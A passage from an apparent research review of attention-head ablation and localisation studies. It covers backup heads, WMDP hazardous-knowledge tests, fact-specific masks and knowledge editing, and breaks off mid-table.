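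The effect can be large in GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John that Li and Janson used. When "Mary" is the right ending, three heads help to write it. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" is 2.57 on a logarithmic scale, and that removing all three heads lowers it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

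Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head in any score that examines heads one at a time in the intact model. Their solution is to remove the main heads first and then measure how much each other head's effect has grown:

$$\text{score}(u) = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ after the main heads} - \text{effect of removing } u \text{ alone}$$

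This score identified the eight backups with an accuracy of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best score based on the intact model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The accuracy fell to 0.40 when the heads removed first were three others that did similar damage, so the score was not simply measuring general disruption. The method requires knowing the main heads already, but the regression on random knockouts could identify them.

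A component that seems to compensate when another is switched off may have been active all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. They found parts of the network, which they called counterweights, that constantly push against the main signal in proportion to its strength. As an invented example, suppose a component adds 10 to the score of the right answer and a counterweight subtracts 3, for a total of 7. Removing the component leaves the counterweight with nothing to push against, so the total falls to 0. The score drops by 7 rather than 10, even though no other part of the network has replaced the component.

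To test this, Ahmad and colleagues weakened the main signal in steps instead of deleting it. A backup that switches on only in an emergency should do nothing until the signal falls below some level. But 68 of the 81 components they examined responded linearly, of which 52 counteracted the signal and 16 reinforced it. They had chosen the 81 for their links to words about truth and falsehood, so the proportion may not apply elsewhere, and the main signal came from one or two MLP neurons rather than attention heads. In the GPT-2 example, however, seven of the ten heads they could test also responded linearly, and all seven counteracted the signal.

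Both explanations imply that a knockout can understate how much a head contributes. The finding that mathematics depends on a few heads in Llama 3.1 8B still holds, since the model lost 40 points despite any compensation. Smaller effects are harder to interpret. The loss of 11.7 points on code could mean that programming is spread over many heads, or that it depends on a few heads whose loss others can compensate for. Removing five heads chosen by their separate effects cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and the same problem affects the much weaker results that Bair and colleagues obtained for hazardous knowledge.

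## Tests on hazardous knowledge

Bair and colleagues also searched for the heads responsible for hazardous knowledge, using the multiple-choice benchmark WMDP. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the heads they found barely changed the score. In two smaller Llama models, removing a single head lowered the score to chance. But it also lowered the score to chance on MMLU, the general exam, which includes subjects such as law and philosophy, so the head probably has little to do with hazardous knowledge in particular.

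### The WMDP benchmark

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Academics and technical consultants from organisations including the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and SecureBio wrote the questions (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). The first version had 4,157 questions. The version described in *ICCU* (2026) has 3,668, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

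To avoid publishing dangerous information, the question writers asked about knowledge that leads up to, is closely related to or forms part of the hazardous knowledge they were worried about. They dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Each question has four lettered options, so random guessing gets about 25% right. The testing software shows the model the question and options, compares the scores the model gives to A, B, C and D as the next token, and takes the highest-scoring letter as the answer.

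According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working series of steps. High scores are now common in biology. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), three open models (Qwen3.5, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4) answered 79% to 83% of the biology questions and 51% to 59% of the cybersecurity questions correctly.

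Some evidence suggests that the public questions are a fair stand-in for more dangerous ones. Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public set, both before and after unlearning. However, the private questions use the same lettered format, so a change that only disrupted the models' handling of that format would lower both scores.

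### Weak results in Llama 3.1 8B

Removing the five heads selected for each subject lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 72.5% to 72.0% on biology, from 53.2% to 50.0% on chemistry and from 45.9% to 43.3% on cybersecurity. If Bair and colleagues used the 3,668-question version, the model answered about 6, 13 and 52 fewer questions correctly. The average on their four general benchmarks fell by 1.0, 0.6 and 0.9 points, so removing the "biology" heads lowered the general average slightly more than the biology score.

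The paper gives no random-head control for WMDP. Removing five random heads from the same model lowered the MMLU score by 0.2 points on average, and the score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, by 2.8. The spread for ARC Challenge was 3.5 points, so a loss of three points on chemistry is not clearly more than chance would produce.

None of the four search methods found heads whose removal did much damage. One of the methods switches off every head in turn, so it is unlikely that any single head is essential for WMDP, apart from the universal heads that Bair and colleagues excluded. This test does not rule out a group of heads that can compensate for one another.

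The methods also disagreed about which heads matter. All four ranked the same head first for swearing, but each ranked a different head first for biology. The most consistent result was L31H14, a head in the last layer, which three of the four methods listed for biology and three for cybersecurity. Two also listed it for arithmetic. Only one MLP and the final prediction come after this head, so it probably contributes more to producing answers than to retrieving biology knowledge.

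### A single head in the smaller models

The results in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B look completely different. The table gives accuracy before and after removing one head. For comparison, the last row shows one of the universal heads in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model and head | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | ARC Challenge | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
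| Llama 3.2 3B, L0H14 | 64.5 → 23.4 | 45.1 → 24.8 | 40.7 → 25.6 | 60.4 → 23.7 | 46.4 → 46.8 | 65.7 → 64.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, L0H16 | 64.5 → 24.4 | 45.1 → 26.2 | 40.7 → 25.6 | 60.4 → 24.5 | 46.4 → 46.8 | 65.7 → 66.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, L0H22 | 56.5 → 26.0 | 43.6 → 26.0 | 36.4 → 22.4 | 45.9 → 24.6 | 38.1 → 38.0 | 32.9 → 34.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, L1H31 | 72.5 → 72.6 | 53.2 → 52.8 | 45.9 → 46.2 | 68.0 → 67.8 | 55.2 → 22.4 | 78.5 → 1.3 |

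In the 3B model, removing either of two heads is enough to bring all three WMDP subjects and MMLU to about 25%. In the 1B model one head does this. Bair and colleagues call them "knowledge-based multiple choice" heads. (Their appendix also lists five WMDP heads per subject for the 3B model, but the list repeats the one for the 8B model and includes layers that the 3B model does not have. The single-head results above come from a separate table.)

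### What a fall to chance means

A fall to 25% could mean lost knowledge, a lost ability to pick a lettered option, or general damage. General damage is the easiest to rule out, because the 3B and 1B models still solved mathematics problems about as well as before, and their scores on code and sentence completion changed little.

The MMLU result is strong evidence that removing L0H16 does not selectively remove hazardous knowledge, since removing a head that served only such knowledge would not also lower scores in philosophy and law. On the other three general benchmarks that Bair and colleagues used, removing L0H16 from the 3B model lowered the average by less than half a point, so without MMLU the head would have looked like a nearly perfect location for hazardous knowledge.

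ARC Challenge is the best evidence that the model did not lose its factual knowledge as a whole, because it also tests science knowledge and its score did not fall. By default, the software that Bair and colleagues used scores ARC by how probable the model finds the text of each answer, without showing it the options or asking for a letter. Removing the universal head in the last row of the table has the opposite effect, ruining the ARC Challenge score and sparing MMLU and WMDP. In both cases, the results on ARC's science questions differ from those on MMLU's, which suggests that the format matters more than the subject. ARC's questions are easier, though, and cover different facts.

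The position of the heads supports the same conclusion. All three are in the first layer, where attention runs before any MLP, so they cannot carry facts that an MLP has retrieved. A single head is also very unlikely to store the facts for all of MMLU's 57 subjects in its own weights.

The scores are also too low for a model that has only lost knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP. Three language models that saw only the answer options scored between 50% and 55%. Models the team trained from scratch on data with the relevant biology filtered out still scored about 40%. A 3B model that had lost its knowledge of biology but could still compare options would probably score well above 23%.

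These heads therefore most likely help the model use a list of lettered options. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes two stages in this process, with the model first deciding on an option and then connecting it to a letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) found that only one to four of the 32 heads in each layer contribute noticeably to any answer letter. The first-layer heads probably act earlier in the process, perhaps by marking the letters so that later heads can find them, but Bair and colleagues did not investigate the mechanism.

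*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) looks for letter-producing heads on WMDP itself. For questions that the model answers correctly, it adds up how strongly each head promotes the four answer letters, then removes the heads with the highest totals. A head can rank high without promoting the correct letter over the others, so it doesn't need knowledge of biology to rank high. It would be useful to know whether L31H14 is among the top heads. The first-layer heads might not be, because they can affect the letters indirectly, through later layers.

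### Controls that would separate the explanations

Three comparisons would distinguish the explanations, and each explanation predicts a different pattern of results:

| What the removal damaged | Same hazardous facts, without lettered options | Harmless questions from other fields, with letters | Harmless questions from the same science, with letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge only | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged |
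| Knowledge of the science in general | Falls | Unchanged | Falls |
| Ability to choose a lettered option | Unchanged | Falls | Falls |
| The model in general | Falls | Falls | Falls |

Bair and colleagues' MMLU scores cover the middle column for the smaller models. O'Brien and colleagues have built a suitable test of the same facts without answer letters. It uses 1,076 of the WMDP biology questions and leaves out 197 that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer. The software runs the model on each answer separately, without showing the other options, and picks the one to which the model gives the highest probability after a correction for length. If L0H14 only helps with answer letters, removing it should barely affect this score.

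The model still gets credit for preferring the right one of four supplied answers, which is easier than writing the answer. Questions without supplied answers would be a stricter test. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) used a language model to turn texts released with WMDP into questions with free-form answers, but it used these questions to train models to forget and still measured the result with the multiple-choice test.

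Harmless questions from the same science should have their own score, because an average over MMLU can hide a large loss in one subject. If accuracy in one of 57 subjects falls by 30 points, the average over subjects falls by only about half a point. Li and colleagues had this problem when they tried to make the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr forget hazardous knowledge by retraining some of its weights. Zephyr's score on WMDP biology fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The model largely kept its accuracy in college biology, but its accuracy in introductory virology dropped sharply.

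Later studies report such subjects separately. O'Brien and colleagues use high-school and college biology as the harmless comparison and leave out virology because it overlaps with WMDP. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, which confines hazardous knowledge to removable parts of a model, compares WMDP biology with a group of ten biology and health subjects, and WMDP cybersecurity with a group of four computer-science subjects.

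Extra training can also help show whether a low score reflects missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues worried that their filtered models scored poorly because they had been trained on too few multiple-choice questions, so they trained a filtered model and an unfiltered one on nearly 99,000 more, with the hazardous biology removed. Both gained only about two points on WMDP biology, and the filtered model stayed well behind, which suggests it lacked the knowledge. The same training could be given to a model with L0H14 switched off. If its WMDP score recovered, the model must have retained the hazardous knowledge, since the training questions contained none.

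### Versions of WMDP without the shortcuts

O'Brien and colleagues also made a version of the biology test with answers that are harder to guess. They removed the 405 questions that all three of their test models answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. Their unfiltered model scored 73% on the removed questions and 43% on the rest, while one of the filtered models scored 49% and 35%.

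A model that loses knowledge when heads are removed can keep much of its score on the full test by guessing, which makes localisation look weaker than it is. The score can also fall because the model has lost the ability to compare options, even if its knowledge is intact. The 868-question version reduces both problems, but it still uses answer letters, so it cannot replace the test without them.

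These revised sets cover only biology, and the cybersecurity questions have similar weaknesses. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 of these questions after unlearning in Llama 3.1 8B. An attack on the model raised accuracy on 21 of them, and the right answer was the longest option in 52% of those 21, compared with 14% of the other seven. The sample is tiny, but the pattern matches the one in biology. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, people also judged that 20 of 128 sampled cybersecurity questions did not test dangerous knowledge. The paper estimates that a perfectly targeted removal would therefore leave Gemma 2 9B at about 30% accuracy, rather than 25%.

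### Whether specific heads appear at larger scale

Bair and colleagues suggest that heads for specific knowledge, such as the hazardous knowledge in WMDP, may emerge only in larger models, while smaller ones rely on shared heads for the format. Their results support the claim about smaller models much better than the claim about larger ones. In the 8B model, they found neither the kind of shared head they found in the smaller models nor heads specific to hazardous knowledge.

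Redundancy could explain the change with size equally well. A larger model may have several heads that can handle lettered options, so removing one makes no difference. Removing groups of heads would test this. The comparison also covers only three models from one family, and the two smaller ones come from a later release than the 8B model, so the models differ in more than size. Bair and colleagues report no WMDP results for their Qwen models, which go up to 14 billion parameters. Their suggestion would gain support if removing one head from a large model lowered WMDP biology scores, both with and without lettered options, but left college biology scores unchanged.

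### Fitted masks

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to fit a scaling factor or gate for each attention head to WMDP. The closest is *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), which trains gates with an L1 penalty and tests the result on WMDP, but its gates act on selected MLP neurons. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) fits on-off gates to attention heads while keeping the model's weights frozen. It uses the gates to find heads the model can do without, and studies how removing them affects verbatim recitation of training text.

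The contrastive form of causal head gating, which Nam and colleagues used to separate following instructions from learning by example, would suit WMDP well. An experimenter could fit one mask that preserves the model's answers to questions without letters and disrupts its answers to the same questions with letters, and another that does the reverse. Fitting a mask to the lettered questions alone would probably repeat the problem in the smaller models, because training on many questions at once favours heads that help with all of them.

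## Masks and head studies for individual facts

To find the parts of a model responsible for one fact, an experimenter has to fit the mask to that fact and penalise damage to similar ones. Bayazit and colleagues did this in 2023 for small sets of facts in GPT-2 models, and Elhelo and colleagues did it in June 2026 for single facts in models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. Both studies found small parts of a model whose removal damages the chosen facts but spares most others. Neither gives much evidence of attention heads that serve only one fact.

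### Knowledge-critical subnetworks

Bayazit and colleagues took simple statements such as "A cafe is a restaurant" from two databases of word meanings and common-sense relations, and tested whether the model could supply the last word. Each target set held 11 to 40 related facts. They trained masks over the weights, or over the neurons, in the upper half of the model's layers, to minimise

$$\lambda_1 D(U \,\|\, \tilde p_T) + \lambda_2 D(p_C \,\|\, \tilde p_C) + \lambda_3 D(p_W \,\|\, \tilde p_W) + \lambda_4 \bar\sigma$$

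$D$ measures how far apart two sets of predictions are, $p$ stands for the intact model's predictions, and $\tilde p$ stands for its predictions after the removal. The first term pulls the predictions on the target facts ($T$) towards $U$, which gives every word in the vocabulary the same probability. The next two terms penalise changes on control facts ($C$) and on Wikipedia text ($W$). $\bar\sigma$ is the expected share of entries that the mask removes.

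The table shows the change in GPT-2 small's perplexity, averaged over seven target sets and three random seeds. Perplexity rises as the model assigns less probability to the correct word.

| What the experimenters removed | Share removed | Target facts (162 before) | Control facts (73 before) | Ordinary text (38 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights chosen by the mask | 1.4% | +591 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
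| Random weights | 1.4% | +24 | +15 | +2.2 |
| Neurons chosen by the mask | 4.7% | +716 | +22 | +4.1 |
| Random neurons | 4.7% | +24 | +8 | +8.3 |

The weight masks are specific, leaving more than 98% of the weights in place and barely affecting the control facts. The neuron masks damage the control facts more than random removal does, probably because most neurons contribute to many facts.

Two details make the result less impressive than it looks. The masks cover about 42 million weights in GPT-2 small, so 1.4% is roughly 600,000 weights, for sets of at most 19 facts. The model also predicted these facts poorly before the removal. Its perplexity of 162 corresponds to a probability of about 0.6% for the right word, which ranked 45th on average before the removal and about 366th after it. The larger GPT-2 models predicted the facts somewhat better, and the method still worked on them.

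The penalty on control facts is essential. When Bayazit and colleagues dropped it, perplexity rose by about 21,000 on the target facts but also by about 1,700 on the control facts. Disrupting predictions for every statement of this form was apparently easier to learn than removing a few facts.

Different random seeds gave very different masks for the same facts. On average, two weight masks shared only 3% to 4% of the weights that either one selected, compared with less than 1% expected by chance. Removing every weight that any of the three seeds' masks selected raised the target perplexity by 1,984, compared with 379 for a single mask, but also raised perplexity on the control facts by 45. Removing only the weights that all three masks shared had almost no effect. A model evidently has many sets of weights whose removal suppresses the same facts, and each fit finds one of them.

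The masks agree more across seeds at a coarser scale. They were densest in similar regions of the model, and within the attention layers much of the density was in particular heads. But these regions were also similar for different sets of facts, so the heads where the masks are dense may handle statements of this kind in general, and the facts may be separated only at the level of single weights.

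Bayazit and colleagues also checked whether a model could make up for the loss. They removed the weights for facts relevant to 363 common-sense questions, then trained the model to answer such questions. When they trained only the final prediction layer, accuracy on the 363 questions was 14 points below that of an intact model trained the same way. Removing weights with a random mask instead left a gap of 3 points. When they trained more of the model that was missing the fact weights, its gap shrank to about 4 points.

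### One mask for each fact and format

Elhelo and colleagues masked heads and MLP neurons together, and fitted a separate mask for every combination of fact and task format. The facts covered capitals, official languages, the locations of landmarks and company headquarters, and the instruments that musicians play. The formats were open questions, filling in a blank, multiple choice, choosing the *wrong* answer from two options, judging a statement true or false, and, for some facts, questions that need two steps. The loss has four parts:

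$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{nec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{spar}}$$

The necessity loss term is $(p_m - \tau)^2$, where $p_m$ is the probability of the right answer after the selected parts are turned off, and $\tau$ is the chance level, which is 0 for open questions, 0.25 for questions with four options and 0.5 for those with two. If the model normally gives the right answer to an open question, "Paris", a probability of 0.9, a mask that selects nothing has a necessity loss of 0.81, while one that lowers the probability to 0.2 has a loss of 0.04.

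The sufficiency term, $(\tilde p_m - p)^2$, uses the placeholder test described earlier. Here $p$ is the intact model's probability of the right answer, and $\tilde p_m$ is the probability after the experimenters insert the selected parts' saved activations. The term is smallest when the inserted activations restore this probability to $p$.

The specificity term sums the squared changes in probability for other facts in the same format and for the same fact in other formats. It applies to both interventions, so switching the parts off should not disrupt those other answers, and inserting the parts' activations should not restore them.

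The sparsity term is the share of heads selected plus the share of neurons selected. With the weight of 10, selecting 1% of each adds 0.2 to the loss. This is worthwhile if it cuts the necessity loss from 0.81 to 0.04, but a mask ten times larger would add 2, which is more than a lower necessity loss alone could offset. The size of the located part therefore depends on the weight the experimenters chose.

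In the toy model from the beginning, selecting heads B and C would stop the answer "Paris" but also disrupt "Tokyo", which the specificity term would penalize. Selecting the MLP neurons that link France to Paris would work better, but every format uses those neurons, so switching them off would also disrupt the true-or-false question about Paris. If real models worked like this, no small set of parts could pass all three tests for one fact in one format.

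### Different parts for different formats

Elhelo and colleagues found such sets in all four models they tested. The masks for official languages in OLMo-2-7B are typical. Switching off the parts selected for one fact in one format lowered accuracy on it by 29% to 89% of its original value. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by no more than 8%. Inserting the saved activations restored 69% to 102% of the accuracy that the placeholder characters had removed (a figure above 100% means the repaired prompt did slightly better than the original). These scores come from phrasings not used in training.

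At the lower end of the range from 29% to 89%, the model still answers correctly most of the time, so the mask does not capture much of what the answer depends on. Formats in which the model judges or chooses an answer were harder to separate than those in which it produces one. Elhelo and colleagues measured this with an entanglement score that averages three quantities: the share of target accuracy that remains, the change for other facts and the change for other formats. A score of 0 means perfect separation. The average score was 0.25 for true-or-false statements, 0.15 for ordinary multiple choice and 0.12 for open questions.

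Some separation between formats is bound to appear, because the model's last steps must differ when it outputs an option number for multiple choice and "Paris" for an open question. It is more surprising that an open question and a fill-in-the-blank sentence, which both have the answer "Paris", depend on parts of the model that an experimenter can switch off separately.

The masks for different formats have no parts in common because Elhelo and colleagues trained a fact's masks one after another and barred each from using parts that an earlier one had selected. When they retrained the masks without this rule, the overlap between formats was still only about 0.05 for neurons and 0.006 for heads, where 1 would mean identical sets. This low overlap is weaker evidence that the formats use different parts than it seems, since Bayazit and colleagues' weight masks barely overlapped even when the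 facts and the format were the same. Their neuron masks did overlap, by 34% to 44%, though they were also much larger. The much stronger evidence is that switching off one format's parts leaves the other formats working.

The tests cannot settle whether the model stores Paris several times. Suppose one shared store supplies "Paris" to every format, and some later neurons pass it on only when the prompt is an open question about France. Switching those neurons off would make only that format fail, and inserting their activations would bring the answer back. They would pass all three tests even though the fact is stored elsewhere. Elhelo and colleagues describe the parts as task-specific encodings, but they do not claim that a located set is the only one. They leave open how many sets encode a fact within a format or across formats.

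The retrained masks are the most informative about attention heads. In Gemma 2 9B they selected no heads, so neurons alone were enough to separate one fact in one format from the rest. The toy model would predict this if heads carry many facts and neurons are more selective. The result could also reflect the penalty, which penalizes one head about as much as a hundred neurons. Elhelo and colleagues do not report how many heads or neurons the masks select in any model, so their masks are hard to compare with LoFiT's 32 heads or Bair and colleagues' five.

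The facts are also an easy case, because Elhelo and colleagues included a fact only if the model answered it reliably in every format. Less familiar facts might depend on other parts of the model. They trained masks for between 17 and 51 facts for each combination of the three main models and five kinds of fact. Where many more facts qualified, they used a random sample to save computing time. Extending the method would take a lot of computing time, since the masks for a single fact took about ten hours to train.

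### When facts appear during training

If all formats drew on one store, a model that had learned a fact in one format should be able to use it in every format it has mastered. Elhelo and colleagues tested this on 105 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B from different stages of its training. They write $E(f,t)$ for the first version that reliably answers fact $f$ in format $t$. With a single store, this should satisfy

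$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(E(f,\text{any other format}),\; E(t)\big)$$

where $E(t)$ is the first version that can answer at least a quarter of all the facts in format $t$. For example, the model became competent at filling in blanks after about 70,000 training steps and at multiple choice after about 99,000. If it could fill in "Paris" by step 70,000, it should also choose Paris from a list by step 99,000.

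The prediction failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 testable fact-format pairs, and for 50.3% in a 32-billion-parameter model. Facts transferred to multiple choice on time in 72% of cases, but to plain sentence completion in only 32%. Facts learned in formats where the model must produce the answer usually appeared in other formats on time, but those learned through multiple choice, or through choosing the wrong answer, rarely did, except in the true-or-false format.

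A single store could explain part of this pattern. A weak trace of a fact may be enough for the model to pick "Paris" from a list but not to produce it unprompted. We would then expect transfer to work mostly from the harder formats to the easier ones. Plain completion has another problem: the test counts only the probability of the expected word, but "The capital city of France is" has many sensible continuations other than "Paris".

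Elhelo and colleagues ran a statistical test that allows for differences in difficulty. They modelled the answer's log probability as the sum of one number for the fact and one for the format, which is roughly the pattern a single store would produce if some formats were harder than others. The test rejected this pattern at every stage of training. In the final model, particular combinations of fact and format accounted for 23% of the variation beyond what the two numbers explained. Difficulty alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the result doesn't exclude a single store. Log probabilities can't exceed zero, so well-known facts bunch together near zero in easy formats, which could produce some of the 23%.

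### Reasoning recovers some of the lost answers

All the masks described so far concern models that answer directly. Elhelo and colleagues repeated the removals while letting the models reason step by step before answering. When Gemma 2 9B was asked where landmarks are located, switching off a format's own parts lowered accuracy by 20% to 72% if the model answered directly and by 12% to 30% if it reasoned first.

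They then switched off parts belonging to a different format. For each fact, they chose the format whose removal did the most damage. Direct answers lost at most 8%, while answers after reasoning lost 11% to 31%. The other models and kinds of fact gave similar results.

Both results make sense if reasoning lets a model retrieve the fact in another form. Asked whether a landmark is in Egypt, the model might first write a sentence that names the country and then judge the statement against that sentence. This would let it answer correctly when the parts for true-or-false statements are missing, and would make the answer depend more on the parts used for producing sentences. So a removal that looks complete in one format may leave the fact easy to retrieve. WMDP scores would not reveal this, because all WMDP questions are multiple choice.

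### Heads that favour memory or context

Studies that look only at attention heads have found heads with clear roles in recalling facts, but these heads are used for many facts. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) identified two heads in GPT-2 small, L9H8 and L10H0, that carry a country's name, such as "France", to the final position when the model has to give the country's capital. L10H0 cannot turn a country into its capital through its own weights, so the answer has to come from elsewhere. The head is also active in many other tasks, including some that require no stored facts.

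Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, set scaling factors by hand. Each of their prompts stated a false capital, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the country's capital. The model could answer with Warsaw, which it memorised in training, or with London, which was in the prompt. They measured how much each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4b raised the score of one city over the other, then multiplied the value vectors of the most promising heads by a number $\alpha$, which is equivalent to multiplying the head output by $\alpha$.

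The best result came from scaling a "memory head", L15H7, by $\alpha = -0.7$. Over all 62,992 pairings of countries and false capitals, the model then gave the city in the prompt 88% of the time and the memorised capital 4%. Yu and colleagues also found an "in-context head", L19H14, which promotes the city in the prompt, but scaling it had a weaker effect. Making the model favour its memorised answers was generally harder.

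Scaling the head by −0.7 reverses its effect, so it lowers the score of "Warsaw" instead of raising it. The experiment therefore shows that the head can strongly influence the answer, but not that the answer depends on it. The head's role is not specific to Poland, since the same factor worked across 248 countries. Yu and colleagues concluded from its weights that it promotes geographical information. They caution that it may have other functions, that other heads may play the same role and that the mechanism may not generalise well.

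The balance between memory and context also depends on how well the model has learned the particular fact. Without any scaling, models kept the memorised capital more often for countries that appear frequently in the training data, and larger models kept it more often overall. The head shifts this balance for all facts together.

### Head corrections that work for other facts

In *Mass-Editing Memory with Attention in Transformers*, Tamayo, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues (2025) probed every head and trained a small change to the best ones. Their method, MEMAT, follows MEMIT, an existing knowledge-editing method that inserts new answers by changing MLP weights. They inserted 1,000 false facts at a time into Åguila-7B, a model for English, Spanish and Catalan.

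They then trained a classifier on each head's output to tell statements with the new answer from statements with the old one. The best classifiers were about 80% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, even when the edit was in Catalan and the test in English. The new facts can therefore be partly read from single heads, although the edit changed only MLPs. Picking the best of so many classifiers slightly exaggerates the accuracy.

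In the last step, they kept the 16 best heads and trained a fixed vector to add to each one's output. For edits in English, the new answer's probability on reworded prompts exceeded the old answer's by an average of 38.5 percentage points with MEMIT alone and 50.0 with the added vectors. The vectors also slightly improved answers about other subjects, which the edits were not supposed to change.

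Tamayo and colleagues then reused the vectors with an edit that inserted entirely different facts, and the margin was 49.6 points, almost the same as before, so the vectors cannot have held the first set of facts. This is not surprising, because each head gets the same vector whatever the prompt, and 16 fixed vectors could hardly encode 1,000 unrelated answers. They more likely increase how much the model relies on the edited MLPs' output, much as the LoFiT adjustments for TruthfulQA seemed to change how a model uses its existing knowledge. As with LoFiT, the gain is weak evidence that these 16 heads are special unless random heads give a clearly smaller gain.

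### Small groups of heads for a concept

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, make a bolder claim. The researchers, from Meta and New York University, conclude that models encode knowledge sparsely, because a group of 3 to 10 heads was enough to control each concept they studied. They begin with a vector $v$ that represents the concept. For "San Francisco" they took it from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal vectors into more interpretable components. They score each head by

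$$S(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\big(W_{O,h}\, z_h(x_i),\; v\big)$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are texts that involve the concept. The score is high if what the head adds to the residual stream points in the same direction as $v$. They keep the highest-scoring heads and multiply all their outputs by one number $s$.

Setting $s = -1$ on five of the 208 heads in Gemma 2 2B stopped the model from naming San Francisco when asked for five cities in California. But it listed New York, London, Chicago, Los Angeles and San Antonio, of which only Los Angeles is in California, so the intervention had evidently damaged more than the model's knowledge of San Francisco. Su and colleagues suspect that the concept vector itself mixes several meanings. With its "dog" heads reversed, the model named the hummingbird when asked which animal barks. These are single examples, without the comparisons with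 neighbouring facts that Elhelo and colleagues built into their loss.

The best measured result is for the language of the reply. On 3,188 French questions, reversing five "French" heads reduced the share answered in French from 85% to under 2%, slightly better than steering the model with the autoencoder's vector directly. All five heads are in the later layers, which fits earlier evidence that multilingual models determine the output language late. But the output language is a general setting that affects every word of a reply, so it is unsurprising that a few heads can control it, whereas a fact needs more selective control.

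For reasoning, Su and colleagues amplified five heads by 1.4 in Llama 3.1 8B and by 1.2 in Gemma 7B. Scores on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, rose from 84.6% to 85.4% in Llama and from 54.4% to 56.7% in Gemma. They had searched over several values of $s$, and the gain in Llama is only about 11 questions out of 1,319, so it could easily be chance. They also applied the method to refusals of harmful requests and to image recognition.

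The groups are small partly because Su and colleagues chose the number of heads by looking for a gap between the highest similarity scores and the rest. The score measures only direction, so a head that contributes very little can rank first if its contribution points the right way, while a head that supplies the fact in another form ranks low. This may be why amplifying the concepts in Gemma 2 2B required a factor of 10,000, at which the model mostly repeated the concept's name.

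The image experiments come closest to a test of specificity. In a model that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, reversing three heads per category reduced recognition of the chosen category to almost nothing, while average accuracy on the others fell relatively little. That accuracy fell more for some chosen categories, and Su and colleagues think this is because similar categories were also affected. But the concept vector is the one the model uses to compute the category's final score, so the method picks the heads that add most directly to that score. Reversing them lowers the score whether or not the model's earlier layers can still tell a tabby cat from other cats.

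## Whether localisation predicts where an edit will work

Many methods for changing what a model knows begin by finding where the knowledge is. Researchers also take a successful edit as confirmation that they found the right place. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this connection on facts in GPT-J and found that the apparent location of a fact barely predicted which layer to edit. Two years later, a similar test on attention heads found that random heads could work as well as carefully selected ones.

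### Causal tracing and ROME

Causal tracing is a form of the restoration test described at the beginning, with random noise in place of the placeholder characters. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model in Hase and colleagues' example gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The experimenter then copies saved activations from the ordinary run into the noisy run, at one token position and a few neighbouring layers, and measures how much of the lost probability returns:

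$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{ordinary}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If the restored probability is 0.47, the tracing effect is about 0.51. Hase and colleagues restored the outputs of five adjacent MLP layers at a time and scored each layer by the largest effect at any token position.

ROME (rank-one model editing) is a knowledge-editing method from 2022 that changes one matrix in one MLP. It treats the matrix $W$ as a lookup table in which a "key" vector $k$, standing for the subject, retrieves a "value" vector $v = Wk$. ROME searches for a value $v^*$ that makes the model give the new answer, then changes $W$ so that $k$ retrieves $v^*$, with as little effect as possible on other keys. In GPT-J it edits layer 6 by default. The developers chose this layer because causal tracing, averaged over many facts, gave the largest effects in the early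 layers.

### Traced layers and edited layers in GPT-J

Hase and colleagues wanted to know whether tracing also works fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, already completed correctly. They edited each fact at nine different layers, each time inserting a false answer, and scored the edit by

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

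where $p$ is the probability of the false answer. If the best place to edit a fact is where tracing finds it, edits at a layer should work better for facts with a large tracing effect there. At layer 6 the correlation was −0.13, so edits did slightly worse on such facts. At most other layers it was close to zero.

They then used regression to see how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained:

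| Used to predict the rewrite score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
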